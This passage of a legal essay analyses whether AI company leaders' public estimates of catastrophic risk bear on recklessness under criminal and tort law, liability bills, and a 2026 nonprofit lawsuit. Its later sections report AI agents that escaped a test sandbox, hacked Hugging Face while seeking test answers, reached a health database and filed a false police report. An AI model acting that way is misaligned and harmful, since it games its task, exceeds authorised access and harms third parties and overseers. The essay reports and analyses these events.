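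Price's rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could be much worse than wrongly taking it seriously. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) likewise argues that general intelligence may not be good for a species in the long run, so people who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable. Neither argument implies a ban. But a leader who says there is a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe, and whose head of alignment science says there is no plan yet for superintelligence, has not come close to showing that the risks are manageable.

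### When the builder would die too

AI leaders and their children would die along with everyone else in an extinction. This makes malice very unlikely and gives the leaders a strong reason to be careful, but it is a poor defence against a charge of recklessness, since a drunk driver also risks his own life as well as his passengers'. The If Anyone Builds It website describes scientists who died or fell ill through their own work, such as the rocket pioneer Max Valier, who was killed by one of his experimental engines in 1930.

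*Risk Ethics* observes that utilitarian weighing treats exposing oneself to a danger for some gain as morally the same as exposing somebody else. Most people see a difference, because a person can accept a risk for himself but not for a stranger. The leaders also stand to gain far more than the public if things go well. Someone who would win fame and billions of dollars may reasonably accept a gamble that a nurse with a modest salary would refuse.

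### Candour and blame

If a sincere estimate makes a leader easier to blame, he might have been better off keeping quiet. That seems unfair, since telling people about a danger is usually better than hiding it. Whether the honest leader is less blameworthy than a silent competitor depends on what the competitor believes.

Suppose two AI leaders build the same models and both believe the chance of catastrophe is 10%, but only one of them discloses that estimate. The honest leader is clearly less to blame, because his warning gives voters, governments and his own staff a chance to do something about the danger. The silent one exposes them to the same risk without that chance. But honesty doesn't make developing the models right. Passers-by can get out of the way if a roofer shouts before he throws a tile, but the public can't escape extinction by being warned about it. Hearing a warning also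 isn't the same as consenting to the risk.

Suppose the silent competitor thinks the danger is nonsense. If Alexander and Ferzan are right, he is less culpable than the honest leader, because he doesn't believe he is imposing any serious risk. Their critics find this hard to accept. *Crime, Culpability and Moral Luck* describes a practical joker who frightens someone without ever thinking that his victim, or a bystander, might use deadly force to stop him. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, the joker cannot be culpable for that danger, however obvious it was. Simons also thinks they require too much awareness from a wrongdoer before calling him culpable.

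I think the competitor's blame depends on how he came to be so calm. If he studied the arguments, listened to people who disagreed and honestly concluded that the risk was negligible, he is less to blame than a leader who believes in a 10% risk and takes it without good reason. But if he dismissed the warnings because they were bad for business, his ignorance is no excuse, and he may well be worse than the leader who looked at the danger and admitted it. Price even calls a dismissive editorial in *Nature*, whose editors were not building AI, "little short of reckless".

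A leader who has put the chance of catastrophe at 25% owes the public a better explanation for continuing than someone who reasonably saw no risk. But if critics treated every honest estimate as an admission of wrongdoing, leaders would probably become more guarded and give fewer of them. The public would then lose a warning and be no safer.

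## What the law counts as knowing or reckless

Courts have long judged people who risk others' lives, and the law defines recklessness more exactly than everyday speech does. The definitions vary by place and between criminal and civil law, so a remark that might help convict someone of murder in Berlin could matter little in a civil case in San Francisco. Judges and legislators developed these definitions with guns, cars and factory machines in mind, so applying them to an estimate of human extinction involves some guesswork.

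### Recklessness in American criminal law

American states write their own criminal laws, but many borrowed their definitions from the *Model Penal Code*. The Code requires practical certainty for knowledge of a result, and an estimate of 10% to 25% falls well short of that. A prosecutor might instead use the Code's looser rule for facts that already exist. A person knows such a fact if he is aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Suppose a company's tests suggest that a finished model is very probably hiding its objectives, and the chief executive decides not to look further. He could count as knowing that it hides them, but he still wouldn't know that it will kill anyone, and a 25% chance is not a high probability in any case.

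Recklessness fits the estimates much better. Under the Code, ignoring the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would act in the same situation. The Code sets no percentage for a "substantial" risk, but Russian roulette is a useful comparison. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing on the first pull, which is in the middle of the leaders' range. Aiming it at a stranger and pulling the trigger is clearly reckless. In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a teenager who had killed a friend in a version of the game. He had pulled the trigger of a five-chamber gun three times, and the court put the chance of a shot at 60%.

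The risk must also be unjustifiable, and the comparison with the gun is less helpful here. The official commentary on the Code describes a surgeon who performs an operation he knows is very likely to kill the patient, because the patient has no other chance. He is not reckless, even though the risk is above 25%. A leader who thinks AI will cure diseases and end poverty may see himself as the surgeon. But the surgeon's patient is already dying and would normally have agreed to the operation, and neither is true of the public.

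The jury decides whether a risk was justifiable, considering the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about. A leader can therefore be reckless even if he believes that the benefits of AI are worth a 25% chance of catastrophe. A sincere belief that his company lowers the total risk would be a stronger defense. If he formed that belief carelessly, he may be negligent, but he is probably not reckless.

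The Code's homicide article, which Open Casebook reproduces, also requires that a person cause a death, whether purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. There would be no trial after human extinction, so the homicide rules matter only for disasters that leave survivors.

### Endangering people without injuring them

Reckless endangerment is the crime closest to the accusation against the AI leaders, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. In Vermont a person commits it by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious injury. Vermont's courts have adopted the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness for this crime, according to a juvenile case on the Vermont Judiciary website.

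New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland, Washington and Oregon have similar offences. Arizona, Tennessee and Texas do too, but theirs require imminent danger, which would probably rule out a catastrophe that might happen in the next decade. The Australian state of Victoria has an offence of reckless conduct endangering life, and Scottish courts punish "culpable and reckless conduct". California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general offence of this kind, and neither does England. Both have narrower ones, such as dangerous or reckless driving.

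Even in Vermont, a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company's work put, or might put, people in danger. The leader's own estimate can't prove this, because experts disagree widely about the risk. A case about a particular incident would be much easier to prove. If a company knowingly gave an AI agent hacking tools and left it poorly contained, and the agent shut down a hospital's computers, the prosecutor could use ordinary evidence to establish the danger, even if every patient survived, and would hardly need the leader's views on extinction.

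### California's implied malice

In California, a person who kills someone can be guilty of murder without intending to kill if he deliberately did something dangerous to life, knew that it endangered life and consciously disregarded the danger. Lawyers call this mental state implied malice.

The leading case is *People v. Watson* (1981). Robert Watson drove to a bar, drank heavily and drove away. He ran a red light, narrowly avoided hitting a car, then sped off and crashed into another, killing a woman and her six-year-old daughter. A judge dismissed the murder charges, but the California Supreme Court reinstated them. It noted that Watson must have known when he drove to the bar that he would have to drive back, and that he had kept speeding after the near miss.

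Watson's near miss may be the part of the case most relevant to AI companies. Before the summer of 2026, a leader could say that loss of control was a theoretical danger. That became harder after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to real organisations' systems. A company that changed nothing after such an incident would look much like Watson after the red light. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards, which counts in their favour even if they had commercial reasons to do it.

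A leader who gives a 10% chance of human extinction plainly knows that AI might endanger life. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a case about two dogs that killed a neighbour, the California Supreme Court held that a defendant must know that her conduct endangers life, but need not know that it will probably kill. The conduct itself must also be dangerous enough. In *People v. Reyes* (2023), the same court required a high degree of probability that the act would result in death, and said that a vague or speculative danger is not enough. A defence lawyer would call the danger of extinction speculative, and could find many experts who agree.

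### England and Germany

English law does not require the risk to be substantial. In the leading case, *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to go out. It spread and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will happen and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about. The boys had not been aware of the risk to the buildings, so the court overturned their convictions.

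On this test, a leader who put the risk at 1% could still be reckless if it was unreasonable to take it. The case would depend almost entirely on his justification. A leader who had never thought about the danger would not be reckless, however obvious it was to others. Under the rule that *R v G* replaced, he could have been reckless for failing to think about an obvious risk. Many lawyers criticised that rule because it punished children and people with disabilities who could not have seen the danger.

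German courts use a different test. Someone who foresees that he may kill has conditional intent, and can be guilty of intentional homicide, if he accepts the death, or reconciles himself to it, for the sake of what he wants. He is only negligent if he seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that nobody will die.

A Berlin case from 2016 tested this distinction. Two men raced their cars through the city centre at night, reaching about 170 kilometres an hour. One of them went through a red light and hit a jeep, killing its driver. A Berlin court convicted both men of murder in 2017, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the verdict the following year. The trial court had found that the intent arose only when the drivers could no longer avoid the crash. It had also not properly considered the danger to the drivers themselves, which mattered because someone who thinks a collision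 may kill him has a strong reason to trust that there won't be one.

At the second trial, the judges found that the driver who hit the jeep had thought himself fairly safe in the kind of collision he had to expect, with his car hitting the side of another. They convicted both men again, and in 2020 the Federal Court upheld that driver's murder conviction. It overturned the other man's conviction, and a court later found him guilty of attempted murder.

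An AI leader could make the self-danger argument better than either driver, because he would have no protection from extinction comparable to a seat belt. He could also point out that Amodei paired his 25% estimate with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". But a German court would ask why he trusted in the good outcome, and it would not help him if his head of alignment science had written that there was no plan yet for superintelligence. Musk's remark that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to a bad outcome, because he would like to be alive to see it, is close to the German definition of acceptance. The self-danger argument would also be weaker for a smaller disaster, such as an attack on a distant city's water supply, because the leader would be in little personal danger.

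### Intent and recklessness in civil cases

Under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and battery, a civil court can order a company to pay for harm. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises this law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the Restatement (Third), reproduced by CALI, a publisher of free law textbooks, a person intends a result if he acts in order to produce it or knows that it is "substantially certain". A 25% estimate is also too low to meet the "substantially certain" standard.

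Large companies can be almost certain that their products will eventually hurt somebody, but this usually doesn't count as intent. In *Intent and Recklessness in Torts*, Henderson and Twerski (2001) compare such a company with a professional baseball player, who is practically certain to hit a spectator with a foul ball over a long season but doesn't intend to do so with any particular swing. They reach the same conclusion about an employer who removes a machine's safety guard to speed up production. Someone will be injured sooner or later, but the injury is not substantially certain for any given worker at any given moment. They think courts should look at separate acts and their direct results, because otherwise every maker of a reasonably safe product would be treated as intending the accidents it causes.

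Helmreich and Pritchard are less willing to let companies rely on low odds. They point out that a corporation often expects a few injuries and proceeds anyway. A low chance of hurting any one person doesn't show that the company took care, because a company completely indifferent to its victims could face the same odds. They don't condemn all such companies, since airlines and hospitals are also bound to kill people occasionally. But an AI company can't prove it was careful just by showing that each conversation with its chatbot is very unlikely to cause harm.

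Recklessness in tort depends more on how easily the defendant could have reduced the risk. Under the Restatement (Third), he must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone in his position. The burden of a precaution must also be so slight compared with the risk that failing to take it shows indifference. Ordinary negligence also depends on the burden of precautions and the severity of the harm, along with its likelihood, according to the Restatement's text in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*.

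Taken literally, this test makes almost any precaution against extinction look cheap. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a company $10 billion and lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. With 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would prevent

8.3 billion × 0.000001 = 8,300 expected deaths.

If we value each life at $10 million, a little less than US regulators usually do, the delay is worth $83 billion, more than eight times its cost. A defender would argue that the delay doesn't lower the risk at all if a less careful rival takes the lead in the meantime. The dispute would then be about whether the precaution works, and a p(doom) estimate doesn't help settle that.

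Henderson and Twerski describe recklessness as "negligence with an attitude". They argue that a reckless person must know that the risk is serious and easy to reduce, and must be callously indifferent to the people he endangers. They also require the risk to be real, because careless thoughts about an imaginary danger don't harm anybody. If the sceptics are right that the danger from AI isn't real, even a leader who sincerely believed in a 25% risk would not be reckless in this sense.

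States define recklessness differently, and the differences could decide a case. Ohio's Supreme Court requires conscious disregard of, or indifference to, a "known or obvious risk" that is unreasonable and much greater than in ordinary negligence, according to a later decision in the Caselaw Access Project. An estimate of 10% to 25% could meet that test if the company's own work created the risk. Shouse Law, a law firm, says that in California a reckless person knows it is "highly probable" that his conduct will cause harm. A 25% chance is not highly probable in the ordinary sense. California's wording suits cases about individual patients and drivers, where the size of the possible disaster rarely varies this much. Here it seems perverse, because someone could knowingly take a one-in-four chance of killing everybody without being reckless.

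A plaintiff in California might do better to focus on whether the company followed its own rules. The notes to the state's jury instruction on recklessness, *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (Justia), cite a case about a hospital accused of breaking staffing regulations. The court held that a jury could find that knowingly breaking such rules to cut costs, in a way that endangered elderly and dependent patients, was different in kind from simple negligence. A plaintiff could make the same argument against an AI company that ignored its own release tests to beat a rival, though the hospital's staffing rules were public regulations and many AI safety policies are voluntary.

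Civil law is also harder than criminal law on people who say nothing about a risk or avoid learning about it. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), which the legal research company Alexi quotes, the US Supreme Court noted that civil courts generally call a person reckless if he knew of a very high risk or if the risk was so obvious that he should have known of it. Criminal courts generally require that he was aware of it. A leader who dismisses the danger of AI might therefore avoid a criminal charge but still lose a civil case if the plaintiff can show that the danger was obvious.

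### How a remark becomes evidence

American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that its content is true, but they make an exception for party admissions. Someone who sues Anthropic in federal court can use Amodei's public remarks against the company because he speaks for it as chief executive. Those remarks don't bind Anthropic, and its lawyers may explain them or contradict them with other evidence.

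In federal court, an employee's statement can be used as evidence against the employer if he made it while he worked there and it concerned a matter within the scope of his job. Hubinger's post that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence concerned his own job, so it very likely qualifies, even though he called his 10% figure a personal opinion. California's state courts are stricter and usually require that the employee had authority to speak for the company, which often depends on his rank. The same post might therefore be an admission in federal court but not in a California state court.

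Coxon's post is weaker evidence of this kind, because he was announcing that he had resigned. But if he testified that an Anthropic executive had told him privately that she expected AI to kill everyone, a court could treat her words as the company's admission. He would have to name her, which he has not done publicly. A plaintiff could also use his post, without relying on its truth, to show that the company had heard the warning by 8 September 2026.

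Altman's 2015 remarks about the end of the world are admissions by Altman but not by OpenAI, because the company did not yet exist when he made them. They could still help show what he knew when he co-founded it.

The rule allows opinions as well as facts, and the speaker doesn't need first-hand knowledge. But an opinion mostly proves what the speaker thought. If Amodei says there is a 25% chance that things go really badly, the jury learns very little about the danger itself, whereas if he says that a certain model copied itself to an outside server, he is reporting an event. To prove the size of the risk, the plaintiff would need an expert whose methods the judge finds reliable. In cross-examination, the defense would probably bring up Hinton's comment that all such numbers are wild guesses.

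A judge might keep the remark from the jury if the unfair prejudice it would cause substantially outweighs its value as evidence. In a lawsuit over stolen medical records, jurors who heard that "AI could kill all humans" might punish the company for that rather than for the theft.

A general warning is also weak evidence that a company knew about a specific defect. Every car manufacturer knows that tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads each year, but that doesn't prove it knew about a faulty brake in one of its models. Plaintiffs in product cases usually rely on internal tests, customer complaints and similar accidents. The parts of Anthropic's prospectus about models that gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems would therefore be more useful to plaintiffs than its warning about existential risk.

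### Ford's figures

The case over Ford's Pinto, a small car from the early 1970s, provides an example of a damaging internal record. In 1972, a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, another car hit it from behind, and its fuel tank caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

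Ford's own crash tests had shown that the tank could leak at fairly low speeds. Several fixes would have cost a few dollars per car, but one internal document recommended delaying some of them until 1976 to save $20.9 million. The appeals court concluded that Ford had weighed lives against profits and that a jury could find malice, which included conscious disregard of probable injury to others.

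The jury in *Grimshaw* did not see the document most people associate with the case. That document valued a human life at $200,000 and weighed the benefits of preventing fires against a cost of $11 a vehicle. Ford prepared it for federal regulators, and it concerned fires after rollovers across the whole industry. The evidence the jury did see was less shocking but more relevant, because it dealt with the Pinto itself.

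An AI leader's 25% estimate resembles the famous Ford memo more than the evidence that convinced the jury, because it refers to a danger from a whole technology. A record that a particular model had helped testers design a pathogen or had escaped its controls would be the equivalent of Ford's crash tests. If an executive then postponed an affordable safeguard to meet a release date, the plaintiff would have something close to the Pinto case. California has tightened its law since that case, and a plaintiff now needs clear and convincing evidence of despicable conduct and must connect it to an officer, director or managing agent of the company. A chief executive's own decision would easily meet the last requirement.

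*Grimshaw* also suggests that studying a risk can count against a company. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a company more harshly if it had done a cost-benefit analysis before deciding against a safety improvement than if it had done no analysis. Using a higher value for each life in the analysis could lead to a higher award. If real jurors behave the same way, lawyers have good reason to tell AI companies not to write their estimates down.

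### Does safety spending answer the charge?

A leader who employs hundreds of safety researchers will say that he is not disregarding the danger. How well this defence works depends on what "disregard" means. New Mexico's jury instruction for negligent arson, NMOneSource's *14-1704. Negligent arson; "recklessly"; defined*, requires jurors to find that the defendant was "wholly indifferent" to the consequences of his conduct and the safety of others. No frontier developer with a serious safety team fits that description, and the defence should also work in any court that follows Henderson and Twerski's demand for callous indifference.

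Under the Model Penal Code, the defence is weaker. Someone can take precautions and still consciously disregard the risk that remains. A drunk man who drives home slowly is more careful than other drunk drivers, but he is still reckless. Safety spending helps a leader if it makes the remaining risk small enough to be reasonable. If he spends heavily and still believes there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, the spending shows that he takes the danger seriously and knows his precautions have not solved it.

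An AI leader may reply that every frontier developer behaves similarly. A jury can consider what others in the industry do, but it doesn't have to accept their standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the American coast because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available safety measure.

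The replacement defence generally fails as a way to deny causation. Courts generally won't let a man who has killed someone argue that somebody else would have killed the victim if he hadn't. A company whose model caused a disaster therefore couldn't deny causing it just because a rival would soon have released something equally dangerous. But a leader could still use the argument as a justification, since a jury that considers the purpose of the conduct may think it reasonable to build AI in order to keep a more careless company from leading. He would need evidence that his company was more careful and that its presence made a difference. Amodei's support for binding rules would help his case, while a record of lobbying against them would weaken a leader's case.

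Causation is the best defence for now. Negligence cases require an injury, and a plaintiff who wants a court to stop AI development before anyone is hurt must usually show that serious harm is likely and imminent. After a smaller disaster, experts could examine the model and trace what went wrong. A lawsuit over extinction would have to come before any injury, because no one would be left to sue afterwards.

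### Candour and the rule on later repairs

If a leader's honest estimate can be used to punish him, other leaders will say less. American evidence law deals with a similar problem. Suppose a customer falls on a shop's broken step, and the owner repairs it the next day. Under the federal rules, the customer can't use the repair to prove that the owner was negligent. Otherwise, owners might leave steps broken to avoid looking negligent. The customer can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was possible if the owner denies it.

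The rule protects only measures taken after an injury. If the owner had told a friend the week before that somebody would break their neck on that step, the remark would be admissible and would probably lose him the case. An AI leader who warns of catastrophe is in much the same position. So is a company that publishes a risk report, because no general rule excludes such a report from evidence.

Legislators could extend the protection to honest risk assessments, but the case for that is weaker than the case for protecting repairs. A repaired step is safer for the next customer whatever the owner's motives, but a warning makes people safer only if somebody acts on it, and a company that could warn without legal consequences would have less reason to act. A narrower rule seems better, one that protects the estimate itself but lets plaintiffs use evidence of what the company did afterwards.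 Courts can also reduce the penalty for candour by holding silent companies responsible for obvious risks under the civil standard, so that leaders gain little by pretending not to see them.

### Liability without a guilty mind

Ordinary liability gives an AI company little reason to worry about a disaster too large for anyone to compensate, because the company would be bankrupt or nobody would be left to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that arise from the kind of failure that could cause such a disaster. Courts would base the amount on the larger, uninsurable disaster that the company had risked.

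An invented example illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, for an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose it also carries a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, for which the victims can sue. To make the company face the full expected cost of the larger disaster, the punitive damages after the smaller accident should be

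$100 million / 0.1 = $1 billion.

Weil would not require malice or recklessness, so the leader's state of mind would matter much less than the size of the risk. A company that spoke openly about the risk would pay no more than one that said nothing about an equally dangerous model. His argument applies only where harm would be uninsurable, as Anthropic's prospectus suggests a catastrophic AI incident might be.

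The proposal faces two serious difficulties. American courts usually award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that few awards of more than nine times the compensation will be constitutional. If the victims of the smaller accident lost $20 million, the award in the example would be 50 times that. Someone would also have to estimate the chance of the larger disaster, on which experts and superforecasters disagree. A jury that used 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000 would award ten times as much, or $10 billion.

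In 2017 the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed an international crime of "postericide", defined as intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about human extinction. The crime would not require any deaths, so a court could act before an extinction happened. McKinnon was thinking mainly of climate change, but her definition could clearly apply to AI.

A leader's high estimate of the chance of extinction would be strong evidence that he was aware of the risk. The prosecutor would still have to show that the leader's company's conduct was fit to cause extinction, and it isn't clear what this requires when it might be that no single company's work is enough. Countries would also have to adopt the crime. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge for the crimes it already covers, and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based,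 is not a member.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, place the duty on governments instead. They argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, even though scientists don't agree on the probability. This approach wouldn't require proof of what a chief executive believed, but it also wouldn't punish him.

### Bills that turn on recklessness

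Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. Under the bill as introduced, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model, would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. The AI must have contributed by helping someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

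OpenAI supported the bill, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill would have helped the company by making lawsuits against it harder to win. If an attack killed a hundred people, their families would need to prove that the developer had been reckless, a term the bill does not define. Under ordinary negligence law, they could win by proving that the developer had been careless.

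The bill would also have made AI leaders' remarks more useful to plaintiffs. A plaintiff who has to prove only negligence can often win without knowing what the chief executive thought. But if she must prove recklessness to overcome the bill's liability shield, his admission that he saw the danger may be her best evidence. If two companies published identical safety protocols and caused identical disasters, the one whose leader had spoken frankly would be easier to sue. So although the bill encouraged companies to publish their safety plans, it would have discouraged their leaders from saying honestly whether those plans were enough.

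SB 3444 has not become law. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, and BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee in July. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower bill in Congress. It would protect developers of AI tools for professionals such as doctors if they disclosed enough about their models, but not if they acted recklessly.

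Another Illinois proposal, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), takes almost the opposite approach. It would let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings, as they can sue the makers of other products. Such cases usually depend mainly on what was wrong with the product and less on what the company's leader believed.

The state eventually chose regulation over either approach to lawsuits. The governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, and it gives private citizens no new right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. From 2028 the largest developers will have to publish how they measure catastrophic risk from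 their models and hire outside auditors to check that they follow their own rules. If a disaster leads to a lawsuit, a jury may learn far more from those documents than from a percentage that a chief executive once gave on stage.

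## Lawsuits that use the leaders' words

On 12 November 2026, a week before Anthropic went public, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, SpaceX Super Intelligence, from building more powerful AI. The plaintiffs were the consumer group Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers of AI.

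*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes the court order the nonprofits want. It would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing, and from letting AI systems independently run research into more capable AI. Existing products could stay on the market. A judge would still need some way to decide what "more capable" means, since a new model may write better code than the old one but be worse at chemistry.

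The order would bind all five companies, so none would fall behind the other four by obeying it. This weakens the replacement defence, because a leader who says he can't stop alone would be stopping along with the other four. But the order wouldn't bind Chinese developers or American companies outside the suit.

### What the plaintiffs quote

In the introduction to the complaint, the plaintiffs rely on these statements:

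- Altman's 2015 line about the end of the world and great companies, his blog post of the same year, and a 2016 remark that he prepares for survival
- Amodei's 25%
- the passage in Anthropic's prospectus about losses too large for the insurance industry
- Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, and his warning of "civilization destruction" in 2023
- Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity"
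- Zuckerberg's acknowledgement of "many important concerns" about superhuman AI, including whether people can keep control of it

The plaintiffs write that the defendants "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. That description fits Anthropic's chief executive better than the other defendants' leaders, but even he didn't say that his 25% estimate referred to extinction. The introduction contains no odds from Google or Meta, and Zuckerberg could have said what he did even if he considered the danger perfectly manageable.

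Some of the quotations would look weaker to a judge who had read the originals. The plaintiffs write that Altman "announced" that AI would probably end the world, and they cite a 2024 article from Stanford for it, but he said it in an onstage interview, in a line built like a joke. They cite a New Yorker profile for his survival plans, but the disasters he mentioned there included a synthetic virus and nuclear war as well as an attack by AI. They also write that the threat Amodei described includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source is a report on his Senate testimony in July 2023, more than two years before he gave the 25% figure to Axios. He may well have had biological attacks in mind in 2025, but the citation doesn't show it.

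The plaintiffs also claim the defendants "know" that their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions" and that "there is no reliable method to control" those systems and prevent harm. Both claims concern current technology, so the plaintiffs can prove them without showing that anyone is practically certain of a catastrophe.

The claim about intentions is easy to support because the companies have published examples of models misbehaving. The claim about control is harder to support because Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet was about superintelligence, and the companies can reply that they control today's models well enough to sell them. Hetzscholdt objects that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding as a lack of control. Nobody can predict with complete certainty how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and people use them because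 others test them and limit the risks. The objection is fair, but makers of aircraft and medicines have to satisfy a regulator before they sell anything.

### Why they don't have to prove recklessness

In the plaintiffs' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Public Citizen co-president Robert Weissman called the companies' practices "reckless". Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the complaint, said the companies were "knowingly developing and deploying" systems that pose catastrophic risk. But the legal claim doesn't require a judge to find that anyone was reckless.

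California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Courts borrow duties from other laws to decide what is unlawful. If a laundry pours solvent into a river in breach of a pollution law and a fishing business downstream loses money, the fishing business can ask a judge to order the laundry to stop. It has to prove carelessness or recklessness only if the pollution law requires that proof. Private plaintiffs can get such an order, and sometimes the return of money that the business took from them, but not damages. The four nonprofits want only the order.

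They borrow three duties, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*:

1. A business must not create a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.
2. It must respect California's policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. The clearest statement of that policy is SB 53, a 2025 law that makes the largest developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks.
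3. It must not get into other people's computers without permission.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, or systems that can escape their developers' control. The borrowed duties fit some of these practices much better than others. Hacking is plainly illegal, but no California statute forbids a company from developing AGI, and SB 53 regulates frontier developers without requiring them to stop.

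A borrowed law can also have its own state-of-mind requirements. California's computer-access law mostly punishes people who act "knowingly", and OpenAI can say that none of its staff knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems. The plaintiffs point to another California law, under which a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. That law is of limited help to them because it concerns harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, which isn't one of the four nonprofits. It also doesn't address whether a company "knowingly" does what its agents do.

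Knowledge can matter in a nuisance case too. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a judgment against three companies over lead paint in older homes. The companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous, and later settled for $305 million. If a judge follows that case, the leaders' warnings could be important evidence, because they show that the AI companies had notice of the danger while promoting their products. The plaintiffs also offer the warnings as evidence that the danger is real, but the warnings are weaker for that purpose because a leader's estimate mainly proves what he thinks.

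The companies could reply that the quotations were loose talk, or even marketing. This defense would be awkward for Anthropic, because it would have to tell a judge that the warnings in its prospectus were exaggerated just after investors had relied on the same document to buy billions of dollars' worth of shares.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The complaint opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they were active for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later.

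Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believe an agent guessed that the platform might hold solutions to the test and searched for them instead of solving the assigned problem. The agent got in through two flaws in the software that processes datasets, one of which exposed passwords and other secrets. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

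The plaintiffs also say that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They add that the companies were reportedly investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. These incidents vary a lot in seriousness. Access to health records could do much more damage than getting round a paywall.

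The incidents may still help the plaintiffs more than the forecasts do. Hugging Face is an actual victim with records of what happened, and OpenAI admits that its agents were responsible. A judge can therefore find that the break-in occurred without deciding whether 25% is a sensible estimate. She can also consider what OpenAI did afterwards, just as it counted against the driver in *Watson* that he sped up after a near miss.

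An earlier lawsuit, filed before there had been any break-ins like these, accused OpenAI and Microsoft of negligence for releasing AI likely to cause human extinction. In *Lawsuit Seeks Halt to OpenAI Artificial Intelligence*, Roitblat judged that complaint long on innuendo and speculation "and short on facts". In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a similar case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, and objected that the complaint was full of policy grievances that didn't belong in court.

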